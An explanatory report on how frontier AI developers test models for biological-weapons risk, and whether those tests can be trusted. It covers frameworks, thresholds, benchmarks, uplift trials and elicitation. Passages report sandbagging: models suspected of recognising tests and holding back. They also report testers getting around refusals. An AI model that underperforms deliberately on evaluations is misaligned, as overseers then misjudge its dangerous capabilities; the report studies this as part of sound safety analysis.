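# Can AI developers' own biological-risk evaluations be trusted?

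## What do AI companies promise, and what depends on their tests?

Biological-risk evaluations test whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. The model's developer chooses the tests, runs many of them itself, decides what result would count as dangerous, and then decides whether to release the model and with what protections. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) publish the most about this work.

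Biology is "dual use", meaning that much of what a vaccine researcher needs to know would also help someone make a weapon. A company therefore cannot simply remove the subject from a model it hopes to sell to drug developers. People who work on the risk often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released the nerve gas sarin on Tokyo commuter trains in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. They worry that AI could lower the barriers for such groups, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the reporters that scientists have reached no consensus on how large the risk is. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using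 Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026). That wording does not establish what the scientists intended.

### From threat model to release

A company sets out its promises in a safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The broadest comparison of these frameworks is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR is not neutral here, since it proposed such policies in 2023. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a framework. All twelve promise some protection against misuse of a released model, nine define levels of ability that would call for stronger protection, and eight name conditions under which they would stop developing a model. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but a California law, Senate Bill 53,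 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

Most frameworks follow much the same steps, starting with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI model, what they would try to do, and which obstacle the AI model might remove for them. The company bases its evaluations on this threat model. Staff then use the results, along with anything outside testers have reported, to judge what the AI model can do. They compare that judgement with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger protections. If the AI model has reached the threshold, the company must add safeguards before release: filters that block dangerous questions and answers, monitoring of accounts, vetting of users who want fuller access, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

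In the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) set out when and how it would test its models. That version took effect in October 2024, and the company has since replaced it. A model went through full testing if automated tests showed a gain equivalent to a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (a measure of training effort that also counts better algorithms), or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Elicitation means trying to bring out everything a model can do, through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Anthropic promised to test versions of the model without safety training, on the assumption that an attacker might steal the weights or use prompts to get around the model's refusals. Staff also had to forecast informally whether further work would raise the scores before the next round of testing.

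All of this went into a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the report had shown that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold. If it had not, Anthropic would treat the model as having reached it and apply ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), its stronger protections against misuse and theft. A second report, on the safeguards, went to the same two people. They made the decision, though outside experts could comment and the board received the reports before a release went ahead.

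The rule about unproven cases is cautious because it puts the burden on showing that a model is safe. But it only helps when the company is unsure, not when it is wrongly confident. If a test understates what a model can do and the staff believe the result, the company releases the model with ordinary protections, and the later steps are never triggered. If a test overstates what a model can do, it costs the company money and irritates its customers, which is a much smaller problem for everyone else.

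OpenAI and Google DeepMind use variants of this scheme. OpenAI has two thresholds in each category of risk, High and Critical. It promises not to release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the danger, and for a Critical model it wants safeguards during development too. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and uses early-warning tests meant to alert it before a model reaches one. When a model reaches a threshold, the company reviews a safety case before launch, which is a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*).

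### Novices, experts and uplift

Companies worry about two kinds of attacker. The novice has basic training, such as an undergraduate course in biology, and wants to make a weapon that already exists. The expert belongs to a skilled team and wants to make something new. OpenAI (2023) explained this distinction in its first framework. Help for novices would greatly increase the number of people able to attempt an attack, and biological and chemical weapons have lower material requirements than nuclear ones. Help for experts matters because vaccines and other defences against a new agent may be weak or nonexistent. Broadly, OpenAI's High threshold now covers the novice and its Critical threshold the expert, while Anthropic has since 2026 used the names CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

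In either case the company is trying to estimate uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources. Suppose twenty biology students attempt the same harmless exercise in planning laboratory work, ten with the internet alone and ten with the internet and the model. If three succeed in the first group and six in the second, the model has doubled the success rate, and that difference is the uplift. If six succeed in both groups, the uplift is zero, however impressive the model's answers look. Zhang and colleagues made the same distinction in a February 2026 paper, quoted in *Silicon meets DNA* (Hindustan Times, 2026). They wrote that models were doing better and better on biology tests, but that it was still unclear whether they helped novices more than the internet did.

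Whether a model counts as dangerous depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. OpenAI compares a model with the tools that existed in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. On either baseline, a new model can count as dangerous even if it adds nothing to what last year's model offered. If a company used last year's model as the baseline instead, it could report a small uplift every year while the total uplift kept growing.

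Even if a model gives people uplift on an exercise, they would still have much more to do before they could carry out an attack. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the research institute's work on AI and biotechnology, describes getting information out of a model as one small step in a long process. The attacker still has to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it.

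### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic published its policy first, in September 2023. OpenAI released a "beta" version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. OpenAI graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and promised to release only models that scored medium or below once protections were in place. It called its estimates of where the levels lay "speculative". Google DeepMind released its framework on 17 May 2024, and *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described it as exploratory.

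Four days later, most of the industry took up the idea. At a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined afterwards. The signatories promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France. They also promised to name thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they had chosen them, and, in the extreme case, not develop or release a model at all if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. They reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the change publicly.

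According to METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories still had no framework in December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Four of the six had signed in Seoul itself, so they had missed their deadline by about ten months. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. The Chinese developer DeepSeek never signed and is not in the index.

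A company can have a framework without testing for biological danger in any depth. Cohere's framework covers malware and child sexual exploitation, among other things, but METR lists no biological threat in it. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA set no capability thresholds. Five of the twelve companies, including xAI, did not commit to drawing out a model's full ability during testing, and a low score is hard to interpret unless testers do that.

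### From "not capable" to "protected"

In 2024, AI companies argued that their models were safe because they could not do much harm. Dragan and colleagues wrote that the risks in their framework were "beyond the reach of present-day models", and Anthropic said in October that ASL-2, its baseline set of safeguards, was enough for all its models. OpenAI reported somewhat more risk. It rated o1-preview and o1-mini as medium risk because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. It later described deep research, a system that compiles reports from the web, as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help.

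In 2025, AI companies changed their argument for why their models were safe. Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time in May, and by the end of the year OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had also said that their strongest models might have biological abilities dangerous enough to help extremists, though not states. The companies did not say that anyone had demonstrated these abilities. But they could no longer argue that the models lacked them, so they argued instead that the models may be capable but safeguards stop people from using them that way.

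The two arguments require different evidence. A company needs hard tests and determined testers to show that a model lacks an ability. To show that safeguards work, it needs filters that withstand attempts to get round them and security good enough to prevent theft of the weights. Tests of ability still matter under the new argument, because the company uses them to find out whether a model has reached the next threshold. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published with its latest models in November, lists one set of biological tests for High and another for Critical. OpenAI rated both models High and wrote that it was beginning to prepare for crossing "our Critical threshold". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), takes this to mean the threshold for biology.

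AI models have layers of safeguards that can fail separately. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, examined GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI in the three weeks before release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with its external filters switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, although earlier models had refused them without filters. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full protections had refused throughout, so customers would have encountered the weakness only if the filters had also failed. Anthropic uses a blunter safeguard for its leading model, Fable, by sending most biology and chemistry questions to an older model that the company considers safer.

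None of this works unless the developer controls access to the model. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Guerra's team at RAND evaluated several and found that their abilities were "quite comparable" to those of the leading closed models and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. The question of 2024 therefore still applies to companies that release their weights, because if a model has the ability, so does everyone who downloads it.

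### Four meanings of trust

People who ask whether they can trust these evaluations may mean any of four things, and a company can deserve trust in one sense but not another.

Companies can't test the danger directly, because that would mean watching someone build a biological weapon. As Guerra told the Financial Times, "You can't test biology end to end." Companies use substitutes instead, and some are quite unlike the real task. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory OpenAI test in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. That is a fair way to study a research assistant, but predicting results is quite different from building a weapon. Different tests can also give conflicting results. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's own biological tests showed very little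 progress between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. He suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and held back, but this is his best guess from the pattern of scores, and the evaluators may simply have measured different skills.

Published reports may also be incomplete. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It had recorded the gaps in an internal report and thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. That may well be right, but outsiders could not have spotted the problem from the scores alone. System cards also describe a model only as it was at launch. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026)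 follows models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts. Most results stayed flat over a month, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless questions to about 57%. The change concerns excessive caution rather than danger, but a document written at launch could not have included it.

A developer can test its model accurately and report the results in full, but still set the threshold too high. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on risks from AI, noted that Anthropic had not explained how it defined its thresholds, although the Seoul signatories had promised such an explanation, and that the company had described itself as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying that the new version better tracked the threat it had in mind.

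The last question is whether the company does what its framework requires once it has the result. In the same first-year review, Anthropic admitted to finishing a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The delay was trivial, and the company said it had used the time to test more thoroughly. It then lengthened the interval to six months. This shows that a company that writes its own rules can respond to a breach by loosening them, sometimes for good reasons. Anthropic periodically assesses the danger from all its models together in its Risk Reports. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the company's board, has had the power to request an external review of these reports and to approve the reviewer.

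## How do companies test a model for biological risk?

Companies use substitutes for a real attack, ranging from multiple-choice quizzes to supervised laboratory work. Quicker tests generally look less like an attack, but speed matters because new models appear so often. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI runs automated tests, or "scalable evaluations", on every model the framework covers. It reserves slower work, such as laboratory studies and probing by experts, for when it wants to check the automated results.

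### Question benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, so a computer can mark the answers. Specialists, often at an outside organisation, write and check the questions, and most of the cost comes at this stage. The developer then usually runs the benchmark on its own model. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, call benchmarks the only tests in use that allow easy numerical comparison over time and between companies. They reviewed company reports for Epoch AI, a research institute that follows AI progress, and found that three public benchmarks came up most often.

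The hardest of these is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Its 322 questions ask how to fix laboratory work that has gone wrong, often with images, and are meant to be impossible to answer by searching the web. In the format SecureBio recommends, the model has to select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect one, which makes lucky guesses rare. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. In June 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%. In SecureBio's latest tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored similarly. Test-taking tricks could account for some of the gain, so SecureBio wrote a second version with fewer shortcuts, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on that too.

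FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for biology, wrote LAB-Bench to test whether a model would be a useful research assistant. It has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on tasks such as reading figures, handling DNA sequences and planning experiments. Companies use only some of its sections. In one section, the model has to find errors that FutureHouse introduced into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that this reveals much about misuse, since an attacker could look up the correct protocol. OpenAI rewrote the section without multiple-choice options to make it more realistic. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives this as an example of a change that may improve a test but that outsiders can follow only if the company documents it. OpenAI still uses the rewritten version, which appears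 in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026).

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) includes 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. It was designed to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. Ho and Berg compare many of its questions to a science quiz. By June 2025, they considered both WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to separate safe models from dangerous ones. Models had also overtaken human experts on most public biology benchmarks.

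A low score on a benchmark is therefore more informative than a high one, because a model that fails textbook questions is unlikely to be much help to an attacker, but passing them doesn't show that it would be. Harder questions stay informative for longer because models take longer to master them. *RSP Evaluations*, an online guide to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives scores of 0.79 to 1.00 for several models on long written virology tasks, but only 0.40 to 0.57 on VCT.

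### Probing by experts

In expert probing, which companies call red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model. They choose their own questions and judge the answers, so the result is usually an opinion rather than a score. They can follow up a surprising answer and find a danger that no benchmark author thought of, but it is hard to hire people who know enough to recognise such a danger. Some of these specialists work for governments. Anthropic lists red teaming with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, in one earlier system card.

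For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two leading pandemic scientists to use a "railfree" version of the model, which has no biological safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker with little knowledge who is looking for ideas. They concluded that the model was weak at inventing new threats, according to the passage that Turner quotes from the system card. OpenAI kept the details within the testing group because publishing them could be dangerous. That is a sensible precaution, but it means readers cannot tell whether two other scientists would have agreed. The short prompts are also a weakness, because OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns help for experts, who would press the model much harder.

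### Trials with people

An uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps people with a task, ideally by assigning them at random to work with or without it. In a text-based trial, participants write a plan or a protocol but do no lab work. The company or a contractor sets the exercise, and human graders usually mark the results against a rubric. A trial costs much more than a benchmark because each model requires new participants and more hours of grading, but it shows whether people can use the information the model provides.

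Few companies had run human uplift trials by the summer of 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven companies and listed a trial only for Anthropic. Ho and Berg note that OpenAI and Meta had run trials on older models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.

In laboratory trials, participants carry out a harmless exercise at the bench, and the organisers see whether the experiment works. These trials can test hands-on skills that a written plan cannot. They also need a laboratory, supervision and much more time, and Ho and Berg suggest running them perhaps every six months instead of for every release. A trial may overstate the danger because a well-equipped laboratory removes an obstacle that a real attacker would face, or understate it if the trial is short, because a determined attacker could keep trying for much longer.

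In 2025 the research group Active Site ran a laboratory trial with novices. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. A benchmark might have detected the incorrect answers, but it could not have measured how novices used them.

### The Claude Opus 4 trial

To test Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the assisted participants also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic found the participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor. The results of such a trial depend heavily on the scoring, and in this one the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with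 a detailed rubric.

Anthropic put the internet-only baseline at 25% and expressed uplift as a multiple of it. A total uplift of five times would indicate "significant additional risk". Ho and Berg noticed what this implies:

5 × 25% = 125%

If 100% is the highest possible score, the largest possible uplift is four times (100 ÷ 25). Even a group that wrote flawless plans would then fall short of the 125% needed to reach the level of concern, so no result could have alarmed Anthropic. The scale may have gone above 100%, but Anthropic did not give its range in the system card.

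Anthropic also gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8, and Ho and Berg worked out how it might correspond to the fivefold figure. Raw uplift could mean the share of the assisted score that people owe to the model:

(125 − 25) ÷ 125 = 0.8

This definition fits, although Ho and Berg thought it less natural than the plain difference between the two scores. But a difference of 0.8 would not solve the problem either, because the assisted score would have to be 25% + 80% = 105%.

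The small size of the groups also makes the results less certain. In a group of ten, one participant who scores 80 points higher than expected raises the average by eight points.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 anyway. According to its *System card* (2025), the company considered the trial alongside expert probing, virology questions and several other tests, and concluded that it could not rule out the uplift that ASL-3 was meant to guard against. The odd threshold probably did no harm here, but it would have mattered if Anthropic had treated any result below five times as proof of safety.

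By 2026 Anthropic was running a virology trial. *RSP Evaluations* reports that, for Claude Mythos Preview, the control group's average score was 0.27 and the best-assisted group's was 0.68, about 2.5 times as high. Participants with Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

### Tasks for agents

An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. Agent tasks test whether the model can do the work itself. Specialists design the tasks, and a program can often score the results, so the developer can repeat the test without recruiting anyone.

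SecureBio, for example, asks agents to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers about them. The railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across these tasks, sometimes outperforming the published tool. SecureBio also tests whether an agent can get past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The same version scored 69.8% on this test, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. In OpenAI's EUREKA-Bench, which Turner describes, the model has to invent a new method for a prediction problem in computational biology. OpenAI scores accuracy and novelty separately because it thinks scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate.

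In the most ambitious of these tasks, Sequitur Research gave GPT-6.2 Astra a simulated laboratory and a project that would take weeks in a real one. The model had to design experiments on harmless organisms, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. This is directly relevant to OpenAI's Critical threshold, which a model can also reach by completing the whole engineering process for a biological threat on its own. But a simulation includes only the difficulties its designers thought to include, and this one assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

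### Bringing out a model's full ability

All of these tests can underestimate a model if the testers do not try hard enough to draw out its abilities, a process called elicitation. OpenAI aims to match what a capable attacker could extract. It uses the model's highest settings and the best available supporting software, and it tests a version that almost never refuses. If it planned to release the weights, it might also fine-tune the model, since an attacker could do the same. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability because someone may find a better technique after release.

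A model normally gets no marks for a dangerous question it refuses to answer, so its score understates what an attacker could learn from it by getting around the refusals.

GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI released to approved organisations in October 2026, shows how much refusals can affect a score. OpenAI gave it the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training, but allowed it to answer more questions. On a set of biological-risk questions that OpenAI developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and scored 63.3%, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Because the two models have the same weights, the higher score does not mean that GPT-Rosalind-6 knows more biology.

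OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. This correction raised GPT-Rosalind-6 from below the company's indicative threshold for High on this test, which is 80%, to 85.0%. SecureBio instead leaves out the refused questions, which works well unless the model refuses mainly the hardest or the easiest ones. OpenAI's method is more cautious, but it can overstate what the model knows.

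Smaller differences in the set-up also affect scores. On 30 October OpenAI corrected a SecureBio score for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2%, because the model had used web search during the test and the models it was compared with had not. McCaslin and colleagues want companies to report the exact version they tested, which safeguards were active and how they elicited the answers.

Models may also deliberately underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In its framework, OpenAI calls for testers to draw out the model's full ability despite this or, failing that, to make a cautious upper estimate of it. The problem may be growing, since OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, as Mowshowitz notes.

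### How the mix of tests has changed

In June 2025, Ho and Berg counted how many of each company's biological tests were benchmarks. They found four of ten for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (40%), two of four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini (50%), and four of five for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (80%). With so few tests, the percentages depend heavily on how tests are counted. Ho and Berg treated four sections of LAB-Bench as one test, and counting them separately would have raised Anthropic's share to seven of thirteen (54%). Meta said it had tested Llama 4 but gave almost no details. Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had carried out such tests.

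The companies' 2026 documents include more tests of advanced research. OpenAI's addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6 lists eight biological tests. Four cover laboratory troubleshooting and hazardous knowledge, and the other four harder scientific problems, such as predicting how a protein will function. None of the eight headings refers to a trial with human participants. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI added the simulated laboratory and the session with the pandemic scientists.

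Anthropic has kept more of its trials with people. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists an uplift trial in creative biology, and the company later ran the virology trial for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also compares its models with specialists. In predicting function from biological sequences, Mythos Preview did better on average than three-quarters of a group of leading US specialists in machine learning and biology, though it did not consistently match the top tenth.

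Google DeepMind puts its results in a separate document, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which groups biology with chemical, radiological and nuclear information in a single category.

These newer tests are hard to classify in Ho and Berg's count. A prediction task with a known answer might still qualify as a benchmark, but it is closer to research than a quiz about hazardous facts is. A company could therefore rely on benchmarks as much as it did in 2025 but learn more from them.

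### From a score to a judgement

OpenAI sets an indicative threshold for each scalable evaluation in advance. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that affects their meaning, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for more research. It considers all the evidence and does not have to follow the scores. After the correction for refusals, GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the indicative thresholds on three of the four tests for High, and OpenAI kept it in that class.

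The cheap automated tests come first, and their results can determine whether anyone carries out the expensive ones. If every automated score stays below its indicative threshold, the group may decide that the model is not High or Critical and recommend nothing further. This order is reasonable if the automated tests tend to raise false alarms, but unsafe if they miss dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic already treats several models as having CB-1 abilities, so the open question for its strongest models is CB-2. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, Anthropic now asks whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. Anthropic used automated tests and tests with people to judge Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May.

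Anthropic has found it harder to judge whether its models have reached CB-2. In *Claude Fable 5*, the June 2026 system card that also covers Mythos 5, the company decided that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A month later, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and gave it the same ASL-3 protections as Claude Opus 4.8. Comparing a new model with an old one makes it practical to keep up with frequent releases, but if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, its judgement of Opus 5 could be wrong too.

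Anthropic then uses the results in the system cards in its Risk Reports, which also take account of safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel weapons as low but with "substantial uncertainty", even though Anthropic did not think Claude Opus 4.6 could help well-resourced groups make them.

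Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework adds Tracked Capability Levels, which a model reaches before a critical capability level, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update. When a model reaches one of these earlier levels, the company now has to assess the risk and take proportionate measures, rather than waiting for the critical level.

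## Do the tests show how much a model would help an attacker?

A company can conclude more from a low benchmark score than from a high one, because the questions are much easier than an attack. Ho and Berg call high scores "highly ambiguous". As an invented example, suppose that 20 out of 100 models could really help an attacker. A benchmark passes 19 of those 20, but also 40 of the 80 harmless models. Before the test, any one model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. That chance drops to about 2% if the model fails (1 of the 41 that fail), but rises only to about 32% if it passes (19 of the 59 that pass).

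A low score is reassuring only if the testers have brought out the model's full ability. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from AI. Their best example comes from cybersecurity, where GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws in one evaluation. When other researchers gave the model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

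In the invented example, suppose that weak elicitation makes 8 of the 20 dangerous models fail instead of 1. A model that fails then has a 17% chance of being dangerous (8 of 48), only slightly lower than the 20% chance before testing. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle rule out misuse of an existing model if they are better than any attacker at drawing out its abilities. Testers may have that advantage over amateurs, especially if they can use a version without safety training, but they would lose much of it if an attacker stole the weights.

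### Why companies keep needing harder tests

As models improve in general, those that would be no use to an attacker also start to pass the tests. Suppose that 76 of the 80 harmless models now pass the benchmark, along with the same 19 dangerous ones. A model that passes then has a 20% chance of being dangerous (19 of 95), the same as before anyone ran the test. A saturated test like this is no longer valid, meaning that it no longer measures what the company needs to know, even if its questions and answer key are sound.

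This has happened several times already. In one example, described in an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the UK's AI Safety Institute tested a range of models on 101 microbiology questions. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. On the institute's harder questions, which people could not answer with a web search, the best models by 2024 matched biology PhD students who had an hour for each question and could use the internet. In a FutureHouse test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, models still did much worse than PhD-level researchers, although the researchers had tools that the models lacked. By June 2025, Ho and Berg considered that benchmark largely saturated too.

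Each time models passed, critics could reasonably point to something the test had left out, and researchers wrote a harder one. The essay's author worried that by 2025 or 2026, models might match experts on every available test while decision-makers still thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions. Models have come close to that level of performance, but the prediction about decision-makers was too pessimistic in at least one case, because Anthropic applied ASL-3 in May 2025 without proof that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous.

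The same thing has since happened with the threat from experts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), evaluations clearly showed that its 2025 models fell well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. For its current models, the company wrote, "we cannot make that same assurance". This is why it restricted biology so broadly in Claude Fable 5.

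### The sceptics' case

Many researchers doubt that language models add much to the danger. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for this view in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They reviewed the public research and concluded that the popular concern went beyond the evidence. Three of the team worked for Cohere and one for Mistral AI, both language model developers, though most of the others were at universities or independent institutes.

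Their first complaint is about the quality of the studies. In an early, widely cited exercise from 2023, small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to learn about pandemic agents, and the researchers concluded that the technology would make such agents widely accessible. The exercise had no comparison group using only the internet, so nobody could tell what the chatbots had added. OpenAI included a comparison when it tested GPT-4 with 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates, and found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3, but not how many people took part or whether the difference was significant. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific was involved in three of the four studies that Peppin and colleagues compared, so those studies were not fully independent of each other.

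RAND ran the best-documented of these early studies in 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports how 12 teams of three played attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams each also had one of two unnamed language models. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan. Experts in biology and security then scored the biological and operational sides of each plan from 1 to 9, and the researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean. This reflects an attacker's need for both sides to work. A plan that scored 9 on one side and 1 on the other would get 3 overall (the square root of 9 × 1) instead of the ordinary average of 5.

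Plans written with a model averaged 3.30 and plans written without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, so chance could easily explain the difference. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

With only 12 teams, though, the study could not have detected a moderate effect. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. Yet Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes RAND as concluding that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack", a much stronger claim than the study can support.

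One of the models also refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web, so the comparison partly measured the safeguards of 2023 as well as the models' knowledge. A team's members seemed to matter more than its access to a model. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25, even though they had a model. Another extra team, skilled at getting round safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all. But fewer experts judged its plan, and its score didn't go through the group discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attributed the team's success in biology mainly to careful reading of published papers.

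Peppin and colleagues' other objections would apply even to large, well-designed studies. Like Guerra at RAND, they regard information as only an early step in an attack. An attacker also needs a well-equipped laboratory and hands-on skill, which people usually learn by practising beside an experienced scientist. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. They want researchers to study the whole process, and to pay more attention to specialised biological AI tools than to general chatbots.

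How far these obstacles reduce the danger depends on whether one cares about the absolute risk or the relative change in it. Suppose an attack has four independent stages and an attacker has a 10% chance of completing each, so the overall chance of success is 1 in 10,000. If a model raises the chance at one stage to 30%, the overall chance becomes 3 in 10,000. The sceptics are right that the attack will still almost certainly fail, but the model has tripled the risk. The model's help would make no difference only if the attacker had no chance of completing one of the other stages.

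### Are the obstacles overstated?

Ho and Berg agree that company tests have barely covered hands-on skill and access to laboratories, but they think the sceptics may overstate the importance of both. Virologists who discuss these risks do not seem to regard manual skill as much more important than the other obstacles. Much of what scientists call tacit knowledge, such as knowing what probably went wrong with an experiment, is not manual, and a written test like SecureBio's can measure some of it.

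Ho and Berg point out that many people can already use a laboratory, and that an attacker may not need an especially good one. The estimate of 30,000 people can support either side of this argument, because it is a tiny share of the world's population but a lot of people to trust if any one of them could cause a pandemic.

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that models can already guide motivated users through the development of biological weapons, and they want benchmarks that cover the key elements of success in such a project. Their argument makes the danger more plausible but doesn't measure it, because a beginner may not be able to follow guidance that looks adequate to an expert.

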